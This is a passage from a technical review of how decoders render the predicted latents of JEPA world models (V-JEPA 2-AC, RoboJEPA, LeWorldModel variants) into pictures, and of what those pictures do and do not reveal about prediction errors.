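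If a V-JEPA predictor reached this median, the decoded birds could all face left even though the context barely favored that direction. With three equally likely options encoded as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median is (0, 0, 0), which matches none of them. Trained predictors only approximate these optima, but the bird example shows why agreement among samples does not imply that the context determined what they agree on.

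Dinh and Vo argue that the compromise does little harm for images, because a patch's surroundings usually limit what it can contain. Their measurements do not test this well, because the image tests used altered copies of the region that was really there instead of different content that could have filled the gap. For text, they did sample 16 alternatives for each gap. Their argument also fits small gaps better than V-JEPA's large masks. For video forecasting, *VFMF* (2025) describes predictions that become smoother as the context gets shorter, because more futures are possible and the predictor averages over them.

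### Three sources of variation

Since the predictor returns the same features every time, all the variety in the samples comes from the decoder's random noise. If the decoder has learned its task well, that variety still reflects how much the prediction leaves open. Let $y$ be a pixel in the hidden region, $s$ the correct features and $\hat{s}$ the prediction. An ideal decoder trained on predictions draws from $p(y\mid\hat{s})$, and the variance of its samples has two parts:

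$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid\hat{s})=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid s,\hat{s})\mid\hat{s}\big]}_{\text{left open by the correct features}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid s,\hat{s}]\mid\hat{s}\big)}_{\text{uncertainty about those features}}$$

Some variation between samples would remain even if the decoder had the correct features, because the encoder discards detail. The rest arises because the prediction does not determine which features are correct. The context may leave the scene ambiguous, or the predictor may have missed a clue in the context. A real decoder only approximates $p(y\mid\hat{s})$, so its samples can also vary too much or too little.

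The variation in position across samples reflects the combined effect of uncertainty about the scene, the encoder and the decoder. Both teams attributed all of it to uncertainty about the scene, which assumes that the encoder and decoder contribute almost nothing. Their contribution could be estimated by decoding the correct features for the same region.

A predictor that could make several different predictions would allow a more direct separation. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) describes one, made by adding a random input to an I-JEPA-style predictor. Its example is a street scene with pavement, a parked car and open sky, where the hidden region might contain a hydrant, a pedestrian or a traffic signal. During training, a small network computes the added input from the context and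 the correct features, while a second network learns to produce suitable values from the context alone. After training, the model draws the input from the second network, and each draw gives a different prediction.

The model has no decoder, but it produces varied predictions and uncertainty maps that correlate with its errors. If someone trained a decoder for it, pictures decoded from the same prediction would differ because of the decoder and the information the encoder discards. Any further differences between pictures of different predictions would reflect the predictor's uncertainty about the scene.

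### Training the decoder on predictions or on encodings

The I-JEPA and V-JEPA teams trained their decoders on the predictor's outputs. For the robot version of V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues instead trained a decoder on the encoder's features of real images and then applied it to predictions. *RoboJEPA* (2026) did the same for another robot world model.

A decoder trained on a predictor's outputs can hide the predictor's systematic errors. Suppose one feature records a bird's horizontal position, and the predictor always puts the bird 10 pixels too far left. The decoder trains on these shifted values paired with the real images, so it learns to draw every bird 10 pixels further right, and its pictures look correct. But a planner that compares predictions with the encoder's features of a goal image doesn't make this correction, so it would be off by 10 pixels every time.

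An encoder-trained decoder would draw the bird in the wrong place, revealing the error. But predictions can be unlike anything in its training data. The blend (0.6, 0.4) from the earlier example is not the encoding of any bird, and the decoder might draw a hybrid, a blur or a bird facing either way. A predictor-trained decoder is trained on such blends. If 60 per cent of the training images behind this prediction showed a bird facing left, a good predictor-trained decoder would draw sharp birds, about 60 per cent of them facing left. This makes it better for showing what information a prediction contains about the hidden pixels, while an encoder-trained decoder is better for checking whether the prediction matches the encoder's output.

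*The JEPA Predictor* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) used the frozen predictors of I-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 to fill in the features of photographs with a large rectangle missing from the middle. I-JEPA's predictions were closer to the encoder's features of the complete photograph than a baseline that used the mean. By the same measure, V-JEPA 2's predictions looked uninformative.

A linear classifier trained on V-JEPA 2's features, with 77 per cent of the patches missing and filled in by the predictor, reached 97.6 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-9, which has nine broad categories. Without the predictor, it reached 82.2 per cent. In pilot tests, classifiers trained on features of complete images fell almost to chance level on features that the predictor had filled in. The predictions evidently contained information about the category, but in a different coordinate frame from the encoder's features. Nguyen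 and Nguyen therefore warn against treating a prediction as what the encoder would have produced if it had seen the missing region.

They attribute the mismatch to a training loss that does not tie the predictor's outputs to the encoder's distances. This explanation is puzzling because the published V-JEPA loss is itself a distance between predicted and target features. The change from video to still photographs may have contributed. Yamada and Tsai's linear layers still worked on predicted features, though less accurately, so the mismatch is not universal.

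Nguyen and Nguyen then combined the predictors with encoders from other families. They used 500 photographs to fit a linear map from each encoder's features to those of the JEPA model. With 77 per cent of the patches missing, I-JEPA's predictor raised the accuracy of CLIP's features from 73.6 to 97.1 per cent on ImageNet-9, and from 15.9 to 52.1 per cent on a test of 120 dog breeds. The linear map alone gave 71.6 per cent on ImageNet-9, so the gain came from the predictor. With only a quarter of the patches missing, seven of the eight combinations of encoder and predictor did worse on dog breeds than the encoder alone, probably because the map loses fine distinctions.

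Prediction alone can't easily explain such high accuracies. Removing 77 per cent of the patches leaves only a frame one patch wide around the photograph, which would rarely show enough of a dog to identify its breed. Yet the combination of CLIP and I-JEPA's predictor was about equally accurate with 25, 56 and 77 per cent of the patches missing (51.8, 50.1 and 52.1 per cent).

The predictor computes its output from the visible patches' features, so it cannot add information about a particular dog that those features lack. One possible explanation is that the features already contained information about the hidden part, as they would if the encoder had processed the whole photograph. Nguyen and Nguyen's formula blanks out the hidden pixels before encoding, which should prevent this, but their description also mentions setting patch features to zero. Until someone resolves this discrepancy,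 the accuracies are weak evidence of how well a JEPA infers hidden content. The mismatch in coordinates does not depend on these accuracies.

For V-JEPA 2, a decoder trained on the encoder's outputs might therefore draw a poor picture from a prediction that contains the right information, while a decoder trained on the predictor's outputs might draw a good picture from a prediction that a planner could not use. Training both decoders for the same model would help distinguish these cases. If only the decoder trained on the predictor's outputs draws the hidden object correctly, the information is present but does not match the encoder's coordinates. The robot version of V-JEPA 2 has a newly trained predictor, so Nguyen and Nguyen's result does not show whether its predictions have the same mismatch.

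## How are the imagined futures of robot world models turned into pictures?

The predictors of I-JEPA and V-JEPA fill gaps in an image or a clip, while a robot world model predicts what will follow an action. To build one such model, V-JEPA 2-AC, Assran and colleagues froze the V-JEPA 2 encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a Franka robot arm.

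The encoder turns each camera frame into a 16 by 16 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers each. An action is seven numbers that give the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The predictor takes the current grid, the arm's state and an action, and outputs the grid for a frame a quarter of a second later. A rollout repeats this step with further actions.

To set a task, the user supplies a photograph of the goal. The planner encodes it as $z_g$ and searches for the actions $a_{1:T}$ that minimize

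$$\lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s, z)-z_g\rVert_1,$$

where $z$ is the encoding of the current frame, $s$ is the arm's state and $P$ is the last grid of the rollout. The search draws 800 random candidates, keeps the ten that end closest to the goal, draws new candidates around those ten, and repeats this for ten rounds. The robot carries out the first action of the result, the camera takes a new frame, and the search starts again.

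The planner never uses a decoded picture, which keeps it fast enough to run on a robot. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose an action. Assran and colleagues also planned with a version of Cosmos, NVIDIA's video-generating model, which took four minutes per action even though it evaluated only a tenth as many candidates. In tests in the same laboratory, V-JEPA 2-AC picked up a cup and placed it correctly in 80 per cent of attempts, while Cosmos did so in none.

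### V-JEPA 2-AC: one frame at a time

Assran and colleagues used a regression decoder, a vision transformer that turns the features of one frame into a 256-by-256-pixel picture. They trained it on the encoder's features of real robot video to minimize squared pixel error. They then applied it unchanged to the predictor's outputs, so it could not learn to compensate for the predictor's systematic errors.

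They chose a simple network that decodes each frame separately because they wanted a tool for interpreting rollouts. A decoder that processed a whole clip could use one latent to fill in what another is missing. For example, if the third latent of a rollout no longer encoded a cup, a video decoder that had learned that cups don't vanish could still draw it using the second and fourth latents. A frame decoder has only the third latent, so a viewer is more likely to notice the loss. The decoder also uses no random sampling, so any difference between two of its pictures must come from a difference between the latents.

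Assran and colleagues showed three rows of pictures for a recorded movement: the real frames, the decoded encodings of those frames, and a decoded rollout that started from the first frame and used the recorded actions. The second row is a recovery check, showing the best the decoder can do with correct features. Its background was already blurry, which they attribute partly to the decoder's limited capacity, so blur in the third row is weak evidence against the predictor. But by the last frame, the cup in the third row was slightly too low, which they attribute to errors accumulating over the rollout.

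That mistake may have had little effect on the robot's actions. In these experiments the planner looked only one action ahead and started again from a fresh camera frame each time, so errors could not accumulate as they do in a long rollout.

They also decoded two rollouts with the same arm movements, one with the gripper closed and one with it open. The cup moved with the closed gripper and stayed in place with the open one. This is better evidence than a single convincing rollout. A decoder's prior might make it more likely to draw a cup near a gripper, but both rollouts used the same decoder, so the difference in the cup's position must come from the predictions. This is still only one example, and it doesn't show how accurately the model predicts the cup's movement.

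### Pictures of subgoals

A planner that always picks actions to get closer to the goal image does poorly on tasks that require moving away from it first. For the pick-and-place tests, Assran and colleagues therefore supplied two intermediate goal images, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner that produces its own intermediate goals as latents. A second world model predicts further ahead in each step, and its first predicted latent becomes the target for a short-range planner like the one above. Given only the final goal image, the hierarchical planner succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts with the cup and 60 per cent with a box, while V-JEPA 2-AC alone succeeded in none.

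A vision transformer decoded these subgoals into pictures, again only for people to look at. The pictures can show whether the plan includes grasping the cup before moving it, which the latent distance does not show. But a subgoal describes a scene that hasn't happened yet, so there is no real frame to compare the picture with.

Small errors are hard to spot in decoded pictures. According to *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, the remaining failures came mainly from near misses and imprecise perception, such as errors in depth. A one-centimetre depth error may barely change a camera image, so a decoded subgoal could look right and still make the gripper miss.

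### RoboJEPA: video from sparse latents

RoboJEPA, released in October 2026, applies the same approach at a larger scale. It trains predictors ranging from 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 datasets covering 12 kinds of robot. The predictors all predict the features of the same frozen encoder, V-JEPA 2.1. The decoder, a diffusion model with about 800 million parameters, produces video instead of separate frames.

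The decoder uses the frozen Cosmos tokenizer, which compresses video eightfold in height and width and fourfold in time. The diffusion model removes noise from this compressed video, and the tokenizer then turns the result back into frames of pixels. The V-JEPA features enter as extra channels at the matching positions in the compressed video's grid.

Each training clip has 33 frames, numbered 0 to 32, but the encoder receives only every fourth frame, starting with frame 0, for a total of nine. The tokenizer compresses all 33 frames into nine steps. The first step covers frame 0 alone, and each later step covers four frames, of which the encoder received only the last. The decoder must learn to generate the other three. When the world model predicts five latents per second, the decoder produces video at 20 frames per second.

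The RoboJEPA team designed the decoder this way on purpose, and they say it has to imagine the missing motion. In a 33-frame clip, 24 frames have no latent of their own. This usually matters little, because an arm doesn't move far in a fifth of a second and the latents on either side limit where it can be. It matters more for brief events, such as a gripper touching a block between two latents. The decoder then fills in exactly when and how they touch, based on the typical robot videos it learned from. A viewer can best judge what the world model predicted from every fourth frame, the ones that have their own latents.

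Even those frames each depend on more than one latent, because the decoder's attention covers a window of four compressed steps. The decoder can use neighbouring latents to make the video coherent, which V-JEPA 2-AC's frame decoder cannot do.

| | V-JEPA 2-AC | RoboJEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Type of decoder | Regression | Diffusion |
| Training input | Encoder features of real frames | Encoder features of real frames |
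| Output for nine latents | 9 frames | 33 frames |
| Uses neighbouring latents | No | Yes |
| Different pictures from the same latents | No | Possible |

RoboJEPA's decoder can use classifier-free guidance because the team replaced the features with zeros in 10 per cent of its training examples. The default guidance scale is 1.0, which avoids the loss of variety that stronger guidance causes. The team calls this the most faithful setting for visualization.

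### Do two sampling steps show that the features fix the picture?

*RoboJEPA* trains its decoder with 1,000 noise levels but generates video in two steps, or four when streaming it continuously. The paper attributes the small number of steps to the features, which "already pin down most of the appearance". If only one picture is compatible with the features, the decoder can go almost straight from noise to that picture.

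The sizes make this plausible. For a frame of 240 by 320 pixels, the encoder produces 300 vectors of 1,664 numbers, or 499,200 numbers. One step of compressed video has 30 by 40 positions with 16 numbers each, or 19,200. The features therefore have 26 times as many numbers as the compressed video they must determine, although they can still leave out a particular detail.

But two sampling steps could also produce acceptable pictures for reasons that have little to do with the features. RoboJEPA's decoder estimates the clean video $x_0$ rather than the noise. Sampling starts from pure noise $\epsilon$, and the highest noise level in training also leaves no trace of the image. The noisy input at the first step therefore carries no information about the video, and the best estimate is the mean $\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid z]$. A regression decoder would return the same kind of average, but over pixels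 instead of compressed video. If that average is usable as a picture, so is the output of the first step.

The sampler then mixes this estimate $\hat{x}_0$ with the original noise,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,\hat{x}_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

and the network estimates the clean video once more from $x_t$. That second estimate is the output.

Suppose the features don't determine one number in the compressed video, which could be −1 or +1 with equal probability. The first estimate is the mean, 0. If the second step is taken where image and noise have equal weight ($\alpha_t=1/2$), an ideal network outputs $\tanh(\epsilon)$. Half of the samples fall between −0.59 and 0.59, although no value in that range is possible, and the samples have only about 40 per cent of the correct variance. With many small steps, an ideal sampler would end at −1 or +1.

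Two-step sampling thus works perfectly if the features determine the video and produces blends otherwise. Sharp pictures that match the real frames are limited evidence for the team's explanation, because the tokenizer may turn a blend into a clean-looking image and a viewer may not notice that fine texture has been averaged away.

Agreement among two-step samples is even weaker evidence that the features encode a detail. The example shows that two-step sampling itself reduces variation, even without guidance, so the reading rule would count too many details as encoded. A direct test would hold the features fixed, draw many samples with two steps and many with fifty, and compare how much each set varies. If the features allow only one picture, the extra steps should change almost nothing. The best places to look would be moments of contact and the frames between latents, where the features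 are least likely to determine the picture.

Even if the features determine the picture, agreement among pictures decoded from a predicted latent would not show that the future was certain. RoboJEPA's predictor returns a single prediction and is trained on absolute error, so it can predict just one of several possible outcomes, as the V-JEPA predictor can with the bird that might face either way.

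### One decoder for many world models

RoboJEPA's predictors all output features in the same space, so one frozen decoder can turn every model's predictions into pictures. The team started each model from the same real frame or frames, gave it the same recorded actions, and decoded the rollouts. They placed the results in rows from the smallest model to the largest, with the real video at the bottom.

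In these comparisons, the larger models followed the real movement more closely and kept more object detail. Only the larger models clearly showed the gripper touching the object and the cloth folding, which the smaller models blurred.

When the models share a decoder, only their predicted latents differ, so systematic differences between the rows must come from those latents. If each model had its own decoder, a better picture might come from a better decoder instead. When two individual pictures are compared, the decoder should also start from the same noise for both, because otherwise some differences could be random.

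Even when models share a decoder, a better prediction may not produce a better picture. A decoder trained on the encoder's features can draw a poor picture from a prediction that contains the right information. Small models' predictions are probably less like real features, so the pictures could exaggerate their disadvantage. A large model's prediction might instead produce a convincing picture of the wrong scene, which readers can help catch by comparing it with the real video in the bottom row.

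The team trained the decoder only on video of 240 by 320 pixels but also used it for some rollouts at 480 by 640. The comparison between models is still fair in the sense that they all use the same decoder, but a flaw that appears in every row may come from the change in resolution.

Wanaskar, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *FactorJEPA*, address these problems more explicitly. Their model predicts street scenes in Indian cities, without robots or actions, and builds each prediction from separate parts for the layout, the people and vehicles, and their interactions. To compare it with other versions of V-JEPA, they use a decoder initialized from Cosmos and an oracle control, which decodes the true features of the future frame. If $x$ is that frame, $z$ its true features, $\hat z$ the prediction and $D$ the decoder, then

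$$\lVert D(\hat z)-x\rVert\;\le\;\underbrace{\lVert D(\hat z)-D(z)\rVert}_{\text{forecast error}}+\underbrace{\lVert D(z)-x\rVert}_{\text{decoder error}}.$$

The second term is the error that would remain if the prediction were perfect. The middle row of V-JEPA 2-AC's pictures serves the same purpose. RoboJEPA's rows instead compare the decoded rollouts with the real video, so they combine the two errors.

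The control can miss forecast errors in objects that the decoder can't draw. If the decoder can't draw a distant pedestrian even from the true features, the pedestrian will be missing from both $D(z)$ and $D(\hat z)$, and the forecast error will look small whether or not the prediction contained the pedestrian.

Wanaskar and colleagues also list three ways to choose the decoder's training data: true features only, a balanced mix of predictions from the competing methods, or each method's own predictions, with a separate decoder for each method. Every choice has its own bias. For example, the first favours methods whose predictions look most like encoder outputs, and the last can hide a method's regular mistakes. A ranking that stays the same under all three is unlikely to depend on the decoder. Wanaskar and colleagues still warn that decoding may blur the scene, miss small agents or reduce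 several possible futures to one, and that a plausible picture does not show that a prediction is correct.

### Pictures beside latent error and robot success

The RoboJEPA team measured prediction error without a decoder, by averaging the absolute difference between predicted and true features over nine steps in scenes the models had not trained on. The error fell as training computation increased. A curve fitted to models with up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, which were around 0.2, to within about 0.001.

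Larger models also succeeded more often on a real robot. The 4-billion-parameter model grasped an object in 60 per cent of attempts, lifted it in 30 per cent and moved it to a new place in 21 per cent. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 67, 50 and 27 per cent. Generally, only models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object. This fits the decoded rollouts, which showed contact with objects only for larger models. The robot trials are stronger evidence than the rollouts because they involve no decoder and test whether the predictions are good enough to act on.

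Lower latent error does not always lead to more successful planning. In one simulated task, the arm had to reach a position behind a kitchen appliance. Models whose latent error had followed the predictable curve did not improve steadily on this task, and a model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. Training had used rollouts of only two steps. When the team extended the rollouts to ten steps and added higher-resolution video in the final stage of training, success began to rise reliably with computation.

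The average error over the whole grid can also stay low when a model loses a small object completely. At the lower resolution each camera view has 300 patches, so an object that covers six of them has only 2 per cent of the weight in the average. A person would probably notice that the object was missing from a decoded picture, which is a good reason to look at pictures even when a precise latent measurement is available.

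Pictures are less useful for checking whether the model predicts the effect of an action correctly. Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC's predictions by moving the arm at random and recording the frames before and after each movement. They searched for the action whose predicted result was closest to the second frame, and compared it with the action the robot took. For movements of about 5 centimetres, the error averaged 1.6 centimetres. Most of it was a rotation, as if the model had the robot's axes turned by an angle that changed almost linearly with the camera's position. A decoded rollout with this error would show the arm moving smoothly in a slightly wrong direction, which would look natural unless the real frame was beside it.

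## What does a decoder do with imagined states unlike those it was trained on?

The decoders for V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA learned from the features of real frames, but people use them to decode predicted latents. A prediction one step ahead of a real frame may still resemble the training data. After a long rollout, the latent may be off-distribution, meaning unlike any the decoder learned from, and the decoder's training then doesn't determine what picture it produces.

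### Why rollouts leave the training data

Errors compound because each prediction becomes the input to the next. Suppose that a single prediction adds an error of at most $\delta$, and that the predictor multiplies any error already in its input by at most $L$. Starting from a real frame, the error $e_k$ after $k$ steps satisfies

$$e_{k+1}\le L\,e_k+\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e_k\le\delta\,\frac{L^k-1}{L-1}.$$

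With $L=1.2$, the error after ten steps can be 26 times that of a single step. Training does not prepare LeWorldModel's predictor for these accumulated errors, because its inputs during training are always encodings of real frames. Maes and colleagues warn that accumulated errors can spoil a plan, so their robot carries out only the first few actions before planning again.

Averaging also makes predictions unusual. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the mean of the possible next latents, which tends to be shorter than the latents themselves. LeWorldModel's training pushes its embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution in which each of the 192 numbers has mean 0 and variance 1. Nearly all vectors from that distribution have a length between 12 and 16. If the input leaves half of the variance undetermined, the mean prediction typically has a length of only $\sqrt{96}\approx 9.8$.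 The next prediction then starts from this shortened vector. The shortening follows from the loss, but it is unclear how far it makes trained predictors drift.

Planning can make the problem worse, since an action sequence may win the search only because the model is wrong about it.

### Four possible outcomes

An imagined latent counts as wrong if it differs from the encoding of the frame that would really follow, in a way that affects the program using it. Decoding the latent can have four outcomes, shown here for a robot about to lift a cup.

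| Outcome | What the latent contains | What the decoder draws |
|---|---|---|
| Correct picture | The cup in the gripper | The cup in the gripper |
| True picture of a wrong latent | The cup still on the table | The cup still on the table |
| Garbled picture of a good latent | The cup in the gripper | A smear, or no cup |
| Plausible picture that hides a wrong latent | No definite position for the cup | An ordinary scene with a cup |

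A viewer without the real frame can spot only the garbled picture as an error, and may wrongly blame the world model for it. Comparing the pictures with the real frame also shows that the cup should not be on the table. But if closed grippers usually held cups in the decoder's training images, the decoder could draw a cup in the gripper even when the latent had lost it, and the picture would still match the real frame.

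### Checking the decoder before reading its pictures

*LePlanner* tests each decoder on unseen frames before using it to interpret rollouts. In the two-room maze, the decoder's squared error is 324 times lower than the error from always predicting the average image. In Push-T, it is 3.7 times lower on frames from new episodes, and 7.1 times lower when test frames may come from the same episodes as training frames. The second figure partly reflects memorisation, because neighbouring frames in an episode are nearly identical.

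The rollouts then appear in the same three rows as V-JEPA 2-AC's: actual frames, re-encoded frames and decoded predictions. In the maze, the re-encoded frames match the actual ones throughout. The predictions are accurate for the first block of five actions, but then the imagined agent stalls at the dividing wall while the real agent goes through the doorway. The decoder is probably depicting an incorrect latent accurately. *LePlanner* attributes the failure to a smooth predictor crossing walls when it should not, but the pictures show the agent failing to cross where it could.

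The mean squared difference between predicted and actual latents rises from 0.10 in the first block to 1.85 or more in later blocks, although the later blocks are incomplete and padded, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. If each number in the latent has a variance of about 1, two unrelated frames would differ by about 2, so the predicted latent was nearly as far from the correct one as a random frame's would be. The decoder still drew a readable maze. Little besides the agent's position changes in this environment, so an agent in the wrong place could account for most of that distance.

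*LePlanner* attributes any remaining gap between the second and third rows to the world model. This assumes that the decoder is as accurate on imagined latents as on encodings of real frames, which the second row does not test. Encoding the imagined picture would help test this. If the result were close to the imagined latent, the picture would be a fair rendering of it.

On Push-T, the error grows gradually from 0.009 to 0.074 over five blocks, and the imagined T-shaped object stays close to its real position. The decoder's blur limits what a viewer can conclude about finer details.

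### A high picture score and a planner that failed

In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added a long-range predictor to a frozen LeWorldModel. The predictor takes a 32-number code summarizing a stretch of actions and predicts the latent at the end of that stretch. A planner searches over these codes and passes the first predicted latent to the original short-range planner as a subgoal. On Push-T, with goals 50 steps away, this lowered the success rate from 52.7 to 38.7 per cent.

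Caselli and colleagues trained a post-hoc decoder to check whether the predicted latents had lost their visual information. It reconstructed frames from their true latents at 36.89 decibels with an SSIM of 0.991, and from predicted latents at 33.08 decibels with an SSIM of 0.983. They infer that the failures more likely come from planning, timing or the choice of subgoals than from latents that contain no useful information.

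That conclusion is cautious and other evidence supports it, but the picture scores are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Most of a Push-T frame never changes, so drawing the average frame every time would score about 23 decibels, by *LePlanner*'s figures. The decoder also trained partly on predicted latents, with the real future frame as the target, so it could learn to correct the predictor's regular errors. And the scored predictions used codes of recorded actions, whereas the failing planner used codes it had found by search.

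Latent errors, which can be compared without a decoder, show how much that difference matters. The figures are mean squared errors for two successive subgoals.

| Source of the action codes | First subgoal | Second subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| Planner's search | 0.347 | 0.011 |

The recorded actions did lead to the goal, but the model gave their predicted result about 20 times the error it gave the planner's choice. The search had found codes for which the model predicted a nearly perfect ending reached through a poor first subgoal. A decoded picture of that ending would probably have shown the block in the right place. The latent distance to the goal would have looked just as good, because the search had minimized it.

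The short-range planner succeeded in 73.3 per cent of attempts when the team gave it latents of real future frames as subgoals, so it could follow good subgoals. The planner's own subgoals decoded into diffuse pictures with no clear position for the block. The pictures could be diffuse because the latents specify no definite scene, or because the decoder cannot draw latents that are unusual but usable. The robot performed poorly when it acted on these subgoals, which favours the first explanation.

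Caselli and colleagues then restricted the search to codes close to those of recorded action sequences. The decoded subgoals became sharper, and success at 50 steps rose to 48.7 per cent, or 64.0 per cent when the robot followed a fixed list of subgoals instead of revising them. The decoder had trained on predictions from recorded actions, so it should produce sharper pictures from any latent closer to those predictions, and sharpness here mainly indicates how close a latent is to the decoder's training data.

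### Objects that vanish or move

In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to objects that don't affect the task. Their model, LeWAM, extends LeWorldModel so that one network predicts both future latents and the robot's actions. As distractors, they added a moving dot and a sliding bar to Push-T, and two wobbling boxes to robot tasks such as Lift, in which an arm picks up an object.

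LeWAM's decoder is a plain convolutional network that was trained after LeWAM was frozen. LeWAM was given three real frames and the recorded actions, and the decoder turned the five frames it imagined into pictures. On Push-T, the block's position was right but its rotation was blurry. The rotation was equally blurry in the decoded versions of the three real frames, so the rollout did not cause the blur. The distractors were almost completely missing from the imagined frames. On Lift, the boxes were either missing or in the wrong place.

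Hegde and colleagues interpret the missing distractors as evidence that the latent does not encode them, and attribute the misplaced boxes to hallucination by the decoder. Linear regression on the latents supports the first interpretation. It explained none of the variation in the distractors' positions ($R^2=0.00$ on both tasks), but 81 per cent of the variation in the task state on Push-T and 42 per cent on Lift. The same regression on the latents of a comparison model trained on compressed pixels explained 79 per cent of the variation in the distractors on Push-T.

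One cause could explain both kinds of error. If the latent does not contain a distractor's position, a decoder trained on squared error draws an average over all its possible positions. A small dot that travels across the table nearly disappears in that average. A large box that wobbles around one spot would still look like a box, but not at its true position in a given frame. If this is right, the decoder fills in the boxes itself, as Hegde and colleagues suggest, and also fills in the bare table where the dot should be. Linear regression can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly, so the latent might still contain some information about the distractors.

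The latents are good enough for the task even though these pictures show the scene incorrectly. LeWAM succeeded in 94 per cent of attempts at Lift when it followed the actions it predicted, and in 97.6 per cent when a planner searched among actions to which the model assigned high probability. When planners searched over arbitrary actions instead, every model's average success across all tasks fell to between 3 and 8 per cent. Hegde and colleagues conclude that the search exploited errors in the predicted futures.

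### Training the decoder on rollouts

An obvious remedy is to include rollouts in the decoder's training data. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, measured the effect on a chaotic physical system governed by the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. Their model takes as input a field sampled at 64 points rather than a picture, encodes it into a small latent and predicts how it will evolve. Unlike a post-hoc decoder, the model's decoder is trained together with the encoder and predictor, and its error changes both.

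In the standard version, the decoder never trains on a latent more than one step from an observation. The new version adds the loss

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert D(\hat z_{t+k})-u_{t+k}\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat z_{t+k}$ is the latent after $k$ steps of rollout, $D$ is the decoder, $u_{t+k}$ is the true field and $K$ is 128. Shah and Shrestha measured how long a forecast stays useful, meaning that its error remains below half of the field's normal variation. The new loss extended this from 3.87 to 6.97 time units without adding any parameters.

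They also measured how far the latents drift. At each step, they took the distance between the imagined latent and the encoding of the true field at that moment, and divided it by the average distance between the encodings of two unrelated fields. A value of 1 means the imagined latent is no closer to the truth than a random one. After 3.9 time units, this ratio was 0.39 in the standard model and 0.33 in the new one, and both approached 1 by the end of the test.

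The new decoder was also more accurate at equal drift. At a distance of 0.3, its error was 0.28 of the field's normal variation, compared with 0.38 for the standard decoder. At 0.4, the errors were 0.47 and 0.52. The new decoder had the lower error in all three training runs. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the new loss also changes the encoder, and a distance of 0.3 may not be equivalent in the two latent spaces. Shah and Shrestha do not claim to have separated the decoder's contribution from the effect of better predictions.

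Forecasting only requires accurate output, but training the decoder on rollouts can be a disadvantage for inspecting a world model, because it rewards the decoder for matching the real future whatever the latent contains. The training rollouts last 12.8 time units, almost twice as long as the forecasts stay useful. Late in a rollout, the latent may describe a definite but wrong state, and the decoder can reduce its error by drawing an average of the fields that might really have followed. This average hides the wrong state from a viewer. Training a post-hoc decoder on rollouts would reward the same averaging, even though the decoder could not change the world model.

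### The same latents through two decoders

Replacing only the decoder shows how much it affects picture quality. Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*, using image generators that produce DINOv3 features. These features come from a generator instead of a rollout, but the decoder has the same problem of drawing pictures from latents that no encoder produced.

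Let $\delta$ be a small random error in a latent $z$. Its average effect on the picture is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert D(z+\delta)-D(z)\rVert^2\approx\mathrm{Tr}\big(J^\top J\,C\big),\qquad C=\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top],$$

where the matrix $J$ gives the change in each pixel for a small change in each number of the latent. The effect depends on the direction of the error as well as its size. An error in a direction to which the decoder is very sensitive can ruin the picture, while an equally large error in another direction changes almost nothing.

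The standard decoder in Du and colleagues' study trained on the average of features from 23 layers. Their alternative, FuseReg, trains on averages of randomly chosen layers, so it learns to draw the same photograph from many slightly different latents. They gave both decoders the same sets of 50,000 generated latents. One generator produced 23-layer averages, and another produced seven-layer averages, which neither decoder had been built for specifically. The table gives the FID, where lower is better.

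| Latents | Standard decoder | FuseReg |
|---|---|---|
| Seven layers, no guidance | 27.73 | 1.92 |
| Seven layers, with guidance | 16.35 | 1.42 |
| 23 layers, no guidance | 3.01 | 2.21 |
| 23 layers, with guidance | 1.25 | 1.25 |

A decoder built for the seven-layer latents scored 1.65 without guidance, so the latents were good and the standard decoder had decoded them badly. The standard decoder also did badly on seven-layer features of real photographs. It reconstructed the photographs at only 12.51 decibels, about what a decoder would score by ignoring its input, compared with 27.04 decibels from 23-layer features. FuseReg reached 23.77 decibels from the same seven-layer features.

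The drop from 27.73 to 1.92 is larger than the gain a tolerant decoder normally brings, because seven-layer averages are very unlike the standard decoder's training data, while FuseReg's training can include them. On the 23-layer latents that the standard decoder was built for, the gain was much smaller (3.01 to 2.21), and it disappeared with guidance. Even so, this improvement shows that part of the quality loss Singh and colleagues found when generating 23-layer features came from the decoder.

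Adding random noise during training is not enough to make a decoder tolerate unfamiliar features. The standard decoder had trained with noise and still failed. In a shorter experiment, Du and colleagues trained another decoder with random noise as strong as FuseReg's variations. It scored 13.18 decibels on seven-layer features, compared with 23.14 for FuseReg. A decoder for rollouts would probably also need training on the kinds of errors its world model makes.

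Picture quality therefore cannot establish whether a latent is correct. A bad picture may come from a latent that another decoder would draw well. A tolerant decoder may also produce a good picture from a wrong latent, because $D(z+\delta)$ is close to $D(z)$ and the picture hardly shows the error $\delta$. That error still affects a planner that measures distances between latents. Making a decoder more tolerant improves garbled pictures of good latents, but it also makes wrong latents easier to miss.

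### Detecting bad latents without a picture

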